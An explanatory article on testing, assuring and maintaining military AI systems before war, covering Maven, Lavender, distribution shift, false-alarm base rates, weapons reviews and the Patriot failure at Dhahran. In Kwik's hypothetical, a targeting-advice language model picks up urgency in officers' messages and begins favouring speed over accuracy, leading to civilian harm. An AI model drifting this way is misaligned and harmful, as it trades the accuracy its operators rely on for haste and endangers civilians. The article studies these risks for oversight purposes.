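# Assuring and maintaining military AI systems before a conflict

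## What is military AI, and what does it mean to assure and maintain it?

Military AI is software that does work for armed forces that would normally take human intelligence, such as identifying a vehicle in a photograph, sorting reports for a commander or steering an uncrewed aircraft. Armed forces often install it years before they know where, or against whom, they will use it. Assurance means producing evidence that justifies confidence that a system will do what is needed under stated conditions. Maintenance, which official documents usually call "sustainment", is everything people do to keep up a system's performance after fielding (the point at which it reaches its users), including new data, retraining, updates and repairs. Both are separate from wartime protection, which is the defence of a system in use against attack, jamming and deception.

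The United States publishes more about this work than any other country. Its Defense Department, which has also called itself the Department of War since 2025, counted 378 AI use cases as of February 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. A use case is a specific scenario in which somebody uses AI, so a tool in a single office and a system with a hundred thousand users could each count once. The figure therefore gives little idea of the scale of the department's AI use.

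### Four kinds of system

Target recognition means finding objects of military interest in images or other sensor data. The US Navy's Project AMMO (Accelerated Machine Learning for Maritime Operations) does this for sea mines. Uncrewed underwater vehicles scan the seabed with cameras and side-scan sonar, which builds a picture from echoes, and machine-learning models look for mines in the results. Stone (2026), in *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino for options*, reported that the Navy had awarded the company Domino Data Lab a contract worth up to $99.7 million for the software that trains these models, monitors them in the field and sends out corrections. Teaching the vehicles to recognise a new type of mine used to take up to six months, and Domino says it now takes days. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brought commercial suppliers into the project, gave the same figure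 in a blog post reported by Verdict, a technology news site. Both organisations have a stake in the project's success, and the figure measures how quickly a model can be updated, not how many mines the updated model finds.

Decision support systems gather and arrange information for people who must choose what to do. The best-known American example is Maven, a name for two related things. Project Maven began in 2017 as an effort to recognise objects in surveillance imagery using convolutional neural networks, a type of model suited to pictures, according to *Code, Command, and Conflict*, a paper from Harvard's Belfer Center. It helps military commands locate objects in images and video and point analysts to unusual activity in near real time. The Maven Smart System, supplied by Palantir, combines data streams and intelligence from many sources for commanders and helps them choose and strike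 targets faster.

Use of Maven has grown quickly. *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) described a plan to extend it to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations. By September 2026 it had more than 100,000 users, up from about 50,000 in January, according to officials quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). One of them, the department's chief digital and AI officer Cameron Stanley, credited Maven with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during the 2026 campaign against Iran. That figure measures the pace of strikes, not how many targets the system or its users identified correctly.

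Stanley has also said that Maven replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). Such consolidation makes upkeep more important, because a fault in one system now affects work that used to be spread across several, and the older tools may no longer be available as backups.

Autonomous vehicles and weapons carry out tasks without continuous human control. The US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, for example, are uncrewed jets meant to fly alongside crewed fighters. The Air Force bought the aircraft and their "mission autonomy" software under separate contracts in June 2026 (D'Urso, 2026, *U.S. Air Force Awards CCA Production Contracts*). In October, an F-22 fighter directed one of the two designs, the YFQ-44A, in a flight test (Singsit, 2026, *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test*). By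 early December, the other design, the YFQ-42, had launched an air-to-air missile (Singsit, 2026, *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay*). The Air Force plans to have at least 500 of these aircraft by 2032 (Trevithick, 2026, *Fleet Of At least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032*).

Autonomy and AI are different, though people often use the words interchangeably. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), a manual for government test teams, treats autonomy as delegating a task to a machine, and AI as one way to carry it out. US policy defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. An aircraft that navigates by itself but waits for a person to choose each target does not meet that definition.

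General-purpose language models produce text, computer code and other material in response to written requests. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University in China used a model from the company DeepSeek to generate military simulations, according to the Belfer Center. In the United States, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, directs agencies to make the most advanced frontier models broadly available to national security staff. (A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, usually supplied by a private company.)

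Language models are harder to test than systems built for a single task, such as mine detectors, because people use them for jobs that their developers never trained them to do. ChatGPT's ability to write programs somewhat surprised the company that built it. Testers therefore have to find out which tasks a model is reliable for, as well as how well it does any one of them. In February 2025 the Department of Defense described the testing of generative AI, which includes language models, as "still in its infancy".

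### Where a model's behaviour comes from

In conventional software, a programmer writes the rules. Mine-detection software written this way might raise an alarm whenever an echo has a certain length and casts a certain shadow. If it mistakes rocks for mines, an engineer can find and rewrite the line of code responsible.

Most of the systems described above rely on machine learning, in which developers supply examples and let a procedure work out the rule. For a mine detector, people first collect thousands of sonar images and label each one "mine" or "no mine". The model itself is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, its parameters, which start out more or less arbitrary. A training program feeds in an image, compares the model's answer with the label and calculates how the error would change if each parameter rose or fell slightly. It then moves every parameter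 a small step in the direction that reduces the error:

new value = old value − (step size × slope of the error)

The program repeats this over the whole collection many times, until the answers mostly match the labels. For tasks that involve a chain of choices, such as steering a vehicle, developers often use reinforcement learning instead. The model attempts the task many times and gets a score for how well each attempt went.

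An image model may have hundreds of millions of parameters, and a language model billions. Few of them mean anything on their own, so no engineer can open the file and find the rule for recognising a mine. That rule comes from the training images. If every mine in them lay on sand, the model may have come to depend partly on the sand, and nobody would see this in the code. The usual remedy is to add pictures of mines on rock and mud and train the model again.

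This is also why a model can become less useful even though nothing in it has broken. The Department of Defense guidebook says that "software does not wear out," and a model whose parameters stay fixed will give the same answer to the same image in ten years. But the images it receives change when an opponent lays a different mine, the navy fits a new sonar or the fleet sails to another sea. Domino's chief operating officer gave Stone the example of underwater vehicles trained on Russian mines in the Baltic that suddenly have to find Iranian ones in the Strait of Hormuz. A loss of performance that develops after fielding is usually called drift.

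Drift is harder to notice than a mechanical fault such as a leaking pump, because a model that has drifted still produces answers in the usual format. Someone has to measure its performance to detect the change, so the Defense Department's guidebook advises programmes to keep and fund test teams and equipment that they might have cut back or closed once an ordinary system was in service.

### The vocabulary of testing

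Verification checks that developers built a system to its specification, and validation checks that the system meets the real need. A mine detector could satisfy a specification that lists five types of mine and still fail validation because the likely opponent uses a sixth. Both checks also apply to data. Verifying a dataset establishes that its quality is good enough to train a credible model, and validating it establishes that it suits the intended use and environment. Machine-learning engineers use the term "validation dataset" for examples that guide adjustments during training, but good results on those examples do not validate a system in the military sense.

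Developmental testing takes place during design and building to find faults, measure technical performance and risk, and inform the decisions of engineers and managers. Operational testing evaluates the finished product. US law defines it as a field test "under realistic combat conditions" to determine whether equipment is effective and suitable for "typical military users". The emphasis on typical users matters for AI because a tired crew may trust a wrong answer that the engineer who built the model would have questioned.

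Both kinds of testing can use an independent test dataset, which is a set of examples withheld from the developer so that testers can judge how the model performs on new cases. Both can also include regression testing, which means repeating earlier tests after a change to see whether anything that used to work has stopped working.

All of this testing looks for certain properties. NSPM-11, the June 2026 memorandum, requires national security agencies to assure that the AI they adopt is designed to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The White House defines the four words as follows:

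- Reliability is a system's ability "to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions".
- Robustness is its ability "to maintain a level of performance under a variety of circumstances", among them circumstances outside the intended operating conditions.
- Steerability is the ability "to shape the internal behavior of a system" so that it pursues a given set of objectives.
- Controllability is the ability "to monitor the operation and outcomes of a system" and to take corrective action when needed.

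Suppose that a model's specification calls for clear days, and that on clear days it correctly identifies 95 of every 100 ships, month after month. The model is reliable, but it is not robust if its score falls to 50 in fog or when crews hang canvas over their decks. A peacetime record made up of clear days would not show whether the model is robust. The definitions also leave the hardest choices to each programme, which has to decide what counts as "given conditions" and what "level of performance" is good enough.

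### One system from first data to retirement

A navy might want software to recognise ships in photographs from its patrol aircraft. Officers and developers would first agree on a specification that sets the input (pictures from one type of camera), the output (a class of ship, or "unknown") and the score that counts as success. The peacetime task at this step is to write requirements that testers can check, which is one reason the Department of Defense advises involving them so early.

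The navy then needs pictures, which its aircraft take of foreign ships on routine patrols while those ships still sail openly. Analysts label each image. The navy has to check the collection for wrong labels and for gaps, such as too few pictures taken at night or of a rival's newest frigate, and lock away an independent test dataset. A high score is little evidence of how the model will perform in unfamiliar conditions if the test pictures are too similar to the training pictures, but if they are too different, the model may fail without anyone learning anything useful.

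During training, developers write a data card, which records where the pictures came from and how people processed them, and a model card, which records the model's intended uses and known weaknesses. The navy also has to arrange suitable computers. At a conference Harper covered, a senior Pentagon official said the department cannot train a model on classified data in commercial data centres.

Developmental testers try the model by itself first and then aboard the aircraft, with the real camera and data links, and look for conditions that cause errors. Operational testers have an ordinary aircrew use it on a realistic mission. They want to know whether the crew identifies ships sooner and more accurately with the software than without it, and whether the crew notices when the software is wrong.

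The navy first fields the system with one squadron. Before doing so, it has to set the level of performance below which someone must intervene. It also has to prepare a fallback mode, which is a simpler or manual way of doing the task. In this case, crews keep practising recognising ships by eye.

Three years later the rival fits its frigates with new masts, and the software begins to label some of them as merchant ships. Monitoring detects this only if someone regularly compares the software's labels with identifications that people have confirmed by other means. Analysts then collect and label pictures of the altered frigates, developers retrain the model, and testers run regression tests to check that it still recognises tankers. An authorised official approves the new version, and technicians install it on every aircraft. The navy will repeat this process many times, so it has to keep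 staff and funding in place after the original project ends.

Eventually the system is retired, because a better model arrives or the aircraft leaves service. If a new system is replacing it, the old one stays in use until the new one has passed its tests. Technicians then remove every old copy so that no crew relies on an abandoned version, and the navy keeps the labelled pictures and the record of past failures for whoever builds the successor.

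## How does preparing AI in peacetime differ from protecting it during a war?

Armed forces prepare AI systems by assuring and maintaining them before fighting starts. Wartime protection begins once an enemy is trying to defeat a system in use. The same engineers may do both jobs.

### Five differences

The most obvious difference is how much time there is for testing. A peacetime programme can hold back a model for another month of tests, which usually means spending more money and fielding it later. In a war, people may die because of the delay, and a country's leaders can press the army to move faster, which gives it a strong reason to shorten its checks. In *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, a fiercely critical article in the magazine +972, Ben Daniel (2026) recounts an exchange about 48 hours into the Gaza war that began in October 2023. Israel's chief of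 staff told the cabinet that the air force had struck 1,500 targets. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it had not struck 5,000, and the chief of staff answered that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets.

The data differ too. Before a war, a force can gather plenty of data, but much of it comes from exercises, simulations, routine patrols and earlier wars, which don't match the conditions the system will face. In *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum*, the legal scholar Asaf Lubin (2025) gives the example of an imaginary drone fleet called Emberstrike. Its developers train it on records of combat in open country, but the force uses it over a city, where it flags people repairing rooftop antennas as threats. It produces so many alerts that its operators start approving strikes without examining them. Fighting in the city would supply the missing data, but analysts would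 have little time to label the images and often no safe way to confirm what a strike had hit.

An opponent reveals different things in peace and in war. In peacetime its ships sail openly, but it has good reason to keep its best deceptions secret. Kwik (2025), in *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems*, an Asser Institute paper, points out that an attacker needs to find only one input that fools a model, while a defender can block only the weaknesses it knows about. Peacetime testers therefore have to guess what the enemy will try.

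The person who accepts the risk also changes. In peacetime, an official usually decides for a whole class of uses and can consult testers and lawyers. US policy, for example, requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. In combat, a commander decides about one attack, perhaps within minutes. This difference has narrowed in the United States, where the Defense Department has told officials to weigh risks as if the country were already at war.

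Finally, engineers can retrain a model that fails a test, but nobody can reverse a strike on the wrong house. Some peacetime mistakes are also permanent. If developers train a model on pictures that testers meant to withhold, testers can no longer use those pictures to test that model independently. A navy that did not photograph a rival's fleet before a war may not get another chance.

### Which tasks belong where

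These differences make it possible to sort most of the work by when a force can do it.

| When | Task | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Only beforehand | Withholding the test data that will inform the first decision to field a model | After fielding, the result comes too late for that decision |
| Only beforehand | Recording a rival's equipment while it moves openly | The rival will hide or alter it once fighting starts |
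| Only during war | Answering a deception that the enemy has not used before | Nobody can study it until it appears |
| Only during war | Measuring errors against an enemy who is really trying to cause them | Exercises only imitate that enemy |
| Only during war | Suspending a system in one area after reports of wrong targets there | The decision depends on local reports |
| Before and throughout | Monitoring performance | A wartime score means little without a peacetime score to compare it with |
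| Before and throughout | Collecting and labelling data | Both the enemy and the surroundings keep changing |
| Before and throughout | Legal review | A new use, or a newly discovered fault, can undermine an earlier approval |
| Before and throughout | Practising fallback modes | Crews lose skills that they do not use |

The tasks in the last group depend most on peacetime decisions about staff and money, because a force that has never monitored a model will struggle to start during a war.

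### Two regions, and a crisis

A force may fight in one region while it prepares for another. Suppose a navy is clearing Iranian mines from the Strait of Hormuz and also expects to face Russian mines in the Baltic. The navy is at war but is still preparing its Baltic model, so the distinction between preparation and war has to be made for each system in each place. Regan and Davidovic (2023) argue in *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* (Frontiers in Big Data) that testers should repeat some tests whenever a system moves to a new operational environment. In Hormuz, the navy would learn how tired crews use the software and whether its data links hold up. It would learn little about whether the model can find a different mine on a different seabed. The practical difficulty is probably staffing, since the same analysts label pictures for both regions and are likely to be assigned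 first to the region with the fighting.

Updating a system during a crisis is harder. Developers have to hurry, as in war, but they lack combat data, as in peace, because the opponent has not yet shown what it will do. An error may also have larger consequences. Regan and Davidovic quote a warning by the security researchers Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre that rigid machine decisions are especially troublesome before a conflict, when human judgement of an opponent's intentions can prevent escalation.

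It makes most sense to treat such an update as preparation, because the evidence for it comes from peacetime, and to keep the old version ready. How much review it needs depends on what it changes. A patch that prevents jamming from freezing a screen does not change the system's purpose. In *Designing Lawful Military AI*, Assaad and Dorsey (2025) give Maven as an example of a system whose purpose did change, as operators' experiments turned it from video analysis to targeting. They argue that such a change calls for a new legal review.

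The US directive on autonomous weapons, in a passage that Kwik quotes, covers more than changes in purpose. It requires a new senior review if changes in algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures take a weapon substantially outside its earlier approval. A crisis can change several of these even if the code stays the same.

### The Lavender check

The best-known account of a force checking a targeting system during a war is about Lavender, which the Israeli army reportedly used in Gaza. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 and Local Call, relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said the system learned the characteristics of known members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant.

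About two weeks into the war, the sources said, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected. They found the system 90% accurate in identifying affiliation with Hamas. The army then authorised sweeping use of the system, which had previously been only an auxiliary tool. Officers no longer had to examine the intelligence behind each selection. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each person, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

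Random sampling is a sound method, and several hundred cases give a fairly precise estimate. If the sample contained 400 people, a result of 90% would put the true figure between roughly 87% and 93%, with 95% confidence. But this range accounts only for chance variation in who was sampled, and the reported check had larger weaknesses.

A test's results depend on what counts as a correct answer. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said that the training data included civil defence workers under a loose definition of "Hamas operative". If the checkers used the same definition, they could have counted a civilian as a correct identification. Even a correctly identified operative may not be at the address or holding the phone that the army has on file. Sources said that people in Gaza changed phones constantly during the war, and a peacetime test might well have missed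 that problem too.

The other weakness is that the result applied only to the threshold Lavender was using at the time. A senior officer told Abraham that on days when targets ran short, "we attacked at a lower threshold". A lower threshold includes people who resemble known militants less closely, so the share of errors would probably rise, and the earlier 90% figure would no longer apply. At its peak Lavender marked 37,000 people. Even at a 10% error rate, about 3,700 of them would have been marked in error, though the army did not necessarily attack them all.

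The Israeli army disputes the account. It told the Guardian that Lavender is "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources" and not a list of confirmed operatives it may attack. It denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is a terrorist, and said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. In its reply, the army gave no accuracy figure of its own and did not mention a sampling check.

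That denial is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture by a senior Israeli intelligence officer, who described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists". Human Rights Watch (2024) believes the tool was either Lavender or based on the same technology. The lecture does not show whether analysts made independent checks, and it does not confirm the 90% figure. Ynetnews reported that the Guardian published the same figure, but according to Fortune (2024), +972 had shared its sources' accounts with the Guardian, so the Guardian's report does not independently corroborate +972's. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from a British defence research institute, concedes that outsiders cannot fully judge such claims without access to the army's systems.

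It is also uncertain whether this was Lavender's first check. The officer in the lecture said that the army had used his tool in Gaza in 2021, whereas one of Abraham's sources described Lavender as a product of the current war. There may have been earlier, unpublished tests. If the sources are right, though, the army decided to rely on Lavender at scale during the fighting, on evidence gathered in days, while commanders were demanding more targets. An army that sets its definition of a target, acceptable error rate and minimum score before a war at least makes those decisions without that pressure.

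### Weapons reviews under Article 36

The clearest legal duty to examine a weapon before using it comes from Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. During the "study, development, acquisition or adoption" of a new weapon, means or method of warfare, states that have joined the treaty must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". For a target-recognition model, this would include asking whether the model can distinguish soldiers from civilians in the places where the force expects to use it.

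Lubin gives a 2017 count of 174 parties to the treaty and lists the United States, India, Iran and Israel among the countries outside it. Lawyers disagree about whether these countries have the same duty under customary law, which is general state practice that states accept as legally binding. Lubin cites a 2018 study by Natalia Jevglevskaja that concluded they do not. Assaad and Dorsey say they arguably do. Kwik's view is between these two, and sees growing agreement on a more basic duty to make sure that forces can use a new capability lawfully. The United States reviews its weapons anyway. According to Regan and Davidovic, it discloses its review procedure but not its reviews of particular weapons.

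Even for the treaty's parties, it is unclear whether software that only advises a commander counts as a "means or method of warfare". Few countries publicly acknowledge conducting reviews, and those that do have different rules about when to conduct them. Kwik reports that Britain conducts reviews at key milestones of procurement, and that Belgium re-evaluates a weapon if relevant new information appears after the first review.

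Assaad and Dorsey raise perhaps the most serious difficulty with relying on these reviews. They think Lavender could, in principle, have met the formal criteria of Article 36, because the problem was less its design than how the army used it. A review of the tool would have missed this. Reviewers can partly address the difficulty by attaching conditions that become part of a force's operating procedures. They could, for instance, forbid officers to lower a score threshold without a new accuracy check. Such a condition would have addressed one of the reported failures in Gaza, provided that somebody had the authority to enforce it when commanders wanted more targets.

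### Lubin's argument that the law starts too late

Lubin makes the broader complaint that international law has rules for starting and fighting wars but few for the years in which states build their weapons. He argues that those years matter more with AI because developers make thousands of choices that later shape what soldiers see and do. By the time a drone misidentifies a civilian, the people who chose its training data may be far from the scene and hard to hold responsible.

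Lubin reviews existing law to show the gap. The United Nations Charter prohibits threats of force, but lawyers have never developed that rule much beyond the most blatant cases. A war crime requires a connection to an armed conflict, which excludes most peacetime design work. International humanitarian law, the body of rules on conduct in war, applies in peacetime in a few places. Besides Article 36, Lubin discusses duties to shield one's own civilians from the effects of attack, to take "constant care" to spare civilians in military operations, and to teach soldiers the law. He finds each of them too vague, or too little tested, to constrain the development of military AI. He proposes a law of *jus ante bellum*, or just preparation for war, which could take the form of new treaties or, more often, a broader reading of existing duties.

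The philosopher Roger Wertheimer had already criticised this family of ideas in 2015. He wrote that its supporters seem to have started with prescriptions they liked and then presented them as principles of just war to borrow the prestige of the older rules. Another problem, which Lubin acknowledges in his list of open questions, is practical, since states prepare for war in secret and it is unclear who would monitor them.

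Wertheimer's criticism is more an objection to the label than to the substance, since a duty to test a weapon could be a good one however philosophers classify it. Lubin can also point to existing peacetime duties, such as the First Geneva Convention's requirement of instruction in the law "in time of peace as in time of war". The problem of secrecy seems harder to answer. A treaty that required careful design would have little force if no outsider could inspect the training data or the test results, and Lubin does not propose a way for outsiders to inspect them.

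### "Just preparation" as an ethical duty

Regan and Davidovic make an ethical argument that does not depend on any treaty. They say a state may prepare for war because it has to protect people from violent attack, but it must prepare in ways that reduce the risk of starting an unjust war or fighting unjustly. AI-enabled weapons raise both risks because they can fail in unfamiliar conditions and their operators may not understand their recommendations. A state therefore has a duty to test them rigorously and review their legality before deployment. It should also field them gradually and compare them with alternatives, including a person doing the same job.

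The second duty Regan and Davidovic describe concerns other countries. If one state's new weapons frighten its rivals, the rivals may rush their own into service without proper tests, which makes everyone less safe. This is a version of the security dilemma in international relations. AI makes it worse because rivals cannot see an opponent's software from outside and may fear machines that act faster than people can. Regan and Davidovic recommend that states avoid talk of an "arms race" or a decisive advantage, publish how they test their systems, and share some safety methods.

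One objection is that a careful state may fall behind a careless one. Regan and Davidovic concede that sharing safety methods could even help an enemy build weapons that work better. They answer that each state has to weigh this risk against the danger of facing unreliable weapons, and that it can describe its testing process without revealing technical details. They also note that states ordinarily want to test their weapons anyway, because they want to control them.

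This is a good reply to the claim that testing is a luxury, but a less convincing answer to the security dilemma. Regan and Davidovic call a public commitment to testing a "costly signal", but they also say that rivals cannot see what is inside a software-based weapon. They mention having inspectors confirm the tests only as a later step, and without that confirmation a careless state could easily make the same announcement.

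### Iterative Assessment

Kwik assumes that careful testing will still miss some faults. He imagines drones that mistake civilians for targets when the drones see a local clothing pattern from a particular angle. In another hypothetical case, a language model that advises on targets detects urgency in officers' messages and begins to favour speed over accuracy. The developers had tested both systems properly, and nobody acted recklessly. Yet both stay in use for a month while the errors continue, because no one connects the reports.

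Most rules for repeating a legal review apply when the system or its surroundings change, so they would not help in these cases, where only people's knowledge of the system has changed. Kwik therefore proposes Iterative Review, in which reviewers treat every approval as provisional, keep collecting data after fielding and revise the approval when they learn something new.

Because such a process could take longer than a month, he adds a faster one for units in the field. These units would track harm to civilians and share reports with neighbouring units and superiors, and commanders would respond before anyone had found the exact cause. In the drone example, a commander who knows only that the errors involve local civilians could reasonably keep the drones away from them altogether. It would be unreasonable to allow flights wherever nobody is wearing distinctive clothing, because at that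 stage the clothing is only a guess at the cause.

Iterative Assessment is most open to criticism for not preventing the first accident. It lets a force deploy a system with hidden faults that may later prove it unlawful, and those faults are discovered through harm to civilians. Kwik accepts that this tension will probably never go away, but replies that many lawyers already judge a weapon by its normal expected use at the time of the review, and that no amount of testing could cover every situation. In practice, the alternative is often to dismiss each failure as an accident and keep using the system.

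Armed forces may not do this work. Kwik presents the framework as good practice, not binding law, and he admits that tracking civilian harm after every attack takes people and aircraft away from other tasks. He also cites research by Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan, who found that US assessments after strikes often relied on incomplete data and focused on whether the attack had achieved its military aim. An army under pressure to find new targets has even less reason to review past strikes. Kwik's most practical suggestion is to build in software that automatically records a system's inputs and outputs, like an aircraft's flight recorder, so that record-keeping depends less on busy officers writing reports. A force that wants these records in wartime should ask for the software when it orders the system.

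## Why can a system that passed its tests fail when fighting begins?

Test results predict how a system will perform in a war only if the war produces cases similar to those in the test, and wars often don't. Engineers use the term distribution shift when the cases a model meets in use, or how often they occur, differ from those in the data it was trained or tested on. *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a National Academies study of testing in the US Department of the Air Force, calls it "a certainty" that fielded models will meet conditions missing from their training data and behave in ways nobody anticipated.

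### What can change

The inputs can change while the right answers stay the same. A tank in snow is still a tank, but the picture has different colours and contrast. Statisticians call this covariate shift. The probability of seeing a given input, P(x), changes, but the probability of each answer given that input, P(y|x), does not.

Project Maven's image-recognition models repeatedly performed worse when conditions changed. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's book about the project, reports that they had a 70% success rate in Afghanistan but 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. In Ukraine, the models performed poorly in snow and on Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. Manson told Hendrix in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (2026) that sea spray on the lens could sometimes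 stop the software on an uncrewed boat from tracking a ship.

The mix of objects can change while each kind of object looks the same as before. A training range may hold many tanks and few farm vehicles, while the reverse may be true in an inhabited province. This is called label shift. How common each kind of object is, P(y), changes, but what each kind looks like, P(x|y), does not. The model still recognises tanks as well as before, but when tanks are rare, a tank alarm may be far less likely to be right.

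The meaning of a signal can also change. Suppose a navy's software has learned that a certain commercial navigation radar belongs to merchant ships. If a warship switches off its military radar and steers by the commercial one, the software receives exactly the signal it learned and mistakes the warship for a merchant ship. Statisticians call this concept shift because the probability of a source y given a signal x, P(y|x), has changed. A clearer recording of the signal would not help.

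The strike on a school in Minab, on the first day of the 2026 war with Iran, seems to have involved a change of this sort, though the outdated information was probably in a database, not an AI model. The building had stood inside a Revolutionary Guard compound until a wall separated them some time between 2013 and 2016. According to CNN's sources, cited by Air Force Times, US planners had used intelligence that nobody had updated to show the school.

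### Why a good detector can produce mostly false alarms

A change in the mix is the easiest of these to underestimate, because the detector's own error rates need not change at all. Take a detector that finds 90% of targets and wrongly flags 1% of other objects. The share of its alarms that are right depends on how common targets are:

share of alarms that are right = (d × p) / (d × p + f × (1 − p))

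Here d is the detection rate (0.9), f is the rate of false alarms on other objects (0.01) and p is the share of all objects that are targets. If 20% of the objects in an exercise are targets, the share of alarms that are real targets is 0.18 / 0.188, or about 96%. If only 0.2% of the objects in a war zone are targets, that share falls to 0.0018 / 0.01178, or about 15%.

| Out of 10,000 objects | Exercise | War zone |
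|---|---|---|
| Targets | 2,000 | 20 |
| Targets the detector flags | 1,800 | 18 |
| Other objects | 8,000 | 9,980 |
| Other objects it flags by mistake | 80 | about 100 |
| Share of alarms that are right | about 96% | about 15% |

The number of false alarms hardly changes, but there are now very few real targets. An operator who learned in the exercise to trust nearly every alarm would be wrong about five times out of six.

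To get back to 96% in the war zone, engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 12,500. They could make the detector flag only the objects it scores highest, but it would then miss more targets.

Targets can also become more common than they were in the exercise. If 80% of the vehicles on a road belong to an armoured column, nearly every alarm is right, but about 29% of the vehicles the detector leaves unflagged are targets too. In the exercise that figure was between 2% and 3%, so someone who had come to treat unflagged vehicles as safe would now be wrong about ten times as often.

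Maven's record suggests that false alarms are a practical burden. Long after the US military began using it to help Ukraine, it still produced ten incorrect detections per square kilometre assessed, according to *Point, click, destroy*. At that rate, a search of 100 square kilometres would give analysts 1,000 false detections to reject. The review does not give the number of correct detections, so readers cannot calculate from it what share of Maven's detections were correct.

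### What opponents save for the war

The calculation above is optimistic because it assumes that the detector works as well in war as in the exercise. In war, several things usually change at once. Smoke and damage alter the pictures, and aircraft may have to fly higher or farther away to avoid air defences, which changes the viewing angle. Civilians flee and military traffic moves in. The enemy also has a reason to learn what the software detects and change its own appearance to avoid detection.

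Decoy missile launchers made of wood and canvas can cause all the shifts described above. They put unfamiliar objects in front of the camera and increase the number of non-targets. With enough decoys, the outline of a launcher also stops being good evidence of a real launcher.

Camouflage is an older and probably more common cause of failure. Ihor Matviyuk, who directs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting captures "less than half of the targets" because they are still camouflaged. He thought it would do better in a massive offensive, where the targets are in the open. This is a manufacturer's estimate, not a test result, but he had no obvious commercial reason to understate the figure.

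With radar and radio, an opponent can do better than camouflage by keeping some signals unused until war. A military radar can often change its frequency, the spacing of its pulses or the pattern in which it scans the sky. Armed forces avoid using some of these settings, called war reserve modes, where a rival could record them. These modes are valuable mainly because they are unexpected, so a country that practised with them openly would lose most of the benefit.

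Unfamiliar signals are a serious problem for equipment that identifies threats by their signals. An aircraft's warning receiver compares each signal with a stored library, and a missile radar in an unknown mode may match nothing in it, or match something harmless. The US military's joint doctrine in *JP 3-85* covers how to reprogram such equipment when a threat's signal changes. Analysts first have to establish that the change is real, since an odd signal could also come from a fault in the enemy's radar or in the equipment that recorded it. Commanders usually consider changing tactics, such as avoiding the threat, before reprogramming, because new software takes time.

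The same doctrine describes a trade-off that also applies to AI. Technicians can tailor equipment to one region by removing unlikely threats from its library, which makes the equipment faster and its display less ambiguous. But an aircraft sent to another region at short notice would then carry the wrong library.

Peacetime tests cannot include signals that the testing side has never recorded. Testers can invent plausible signals and check whether the system reports "unknown" instead of guessing. This is worth doing, but it covers only signals that the testers can imagine.

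### A clock error at Dhahran

Conventional software can also pass its tests and then fail when used in unfamiliar ways. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 Americans. A Patriot air defence battery was protecting the air base there, but it never engaged the missile. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traced the failure to how the battery's computer calculated time.

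After the Patriot's radar detected a missile, the computer predicted where it would appear next and examined only that part of the sky, called the "range gate". The prediction used the missile's speed and the time of the last detection. The system's clock counted time in whole tenths of a second, and the computer converted that count into seconds with only 24 bits of precision. One tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one third has none in decimal, so the converted time fell slightly further behind with every tick.

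GAO's figures imply that the clock loses about 0.000000095 seconds per tick. The error is trivial after an hour, but after 100 hours, or 3.6 million ticks, it reaches about 0.34 seconds. A Scud travels more than half a kilometre in that time.

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift in GAO's table (metres) | Shift at 3,750 mph (metres) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 | 46 |
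| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 | 115 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 | 575 |

The last column is a check on GAO's arithmetic. The clock errors grow in proportion to the hours, as they should. But the distances imply a missile flying at about 2,000 metres per second, while the text gives a Scud's speed as 3,750 miles per hour, or about 1,680 metres per second, and GAO does not explain the difference.

It does not affect the conclusion, which rests on a separate measurement. Israeli crews had found that the range gate shifted by 20% after eight hours, and the Patriot could not track a Scud once the shift reached 50%. If the shift grows in proportion to running time, it reaches 50% after about 20 hours. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours.

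The Patriot's designers built it to defend Europe against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about 1,500 miles per hour, and they expected batteries to run for only a few hours in one place before moving. Restarting the computer reset the clock to zero, so a battery used as intended would rarely have built up much error. In Saudi Arabia, however, the batteries stayed in fixed positions and faced missiles that flew more than twice as fast.

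The Army had two weeks' warning. Its Patriot office received the Israeli data on 11 February and released corrected software on 16 February. But officials assumed that other crews did not run their systems for eight hours or more at a time, and they never used the data to work out when the Patriot would stop working. On 21 February they warned crews about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack, because arranging wartime transport took time.

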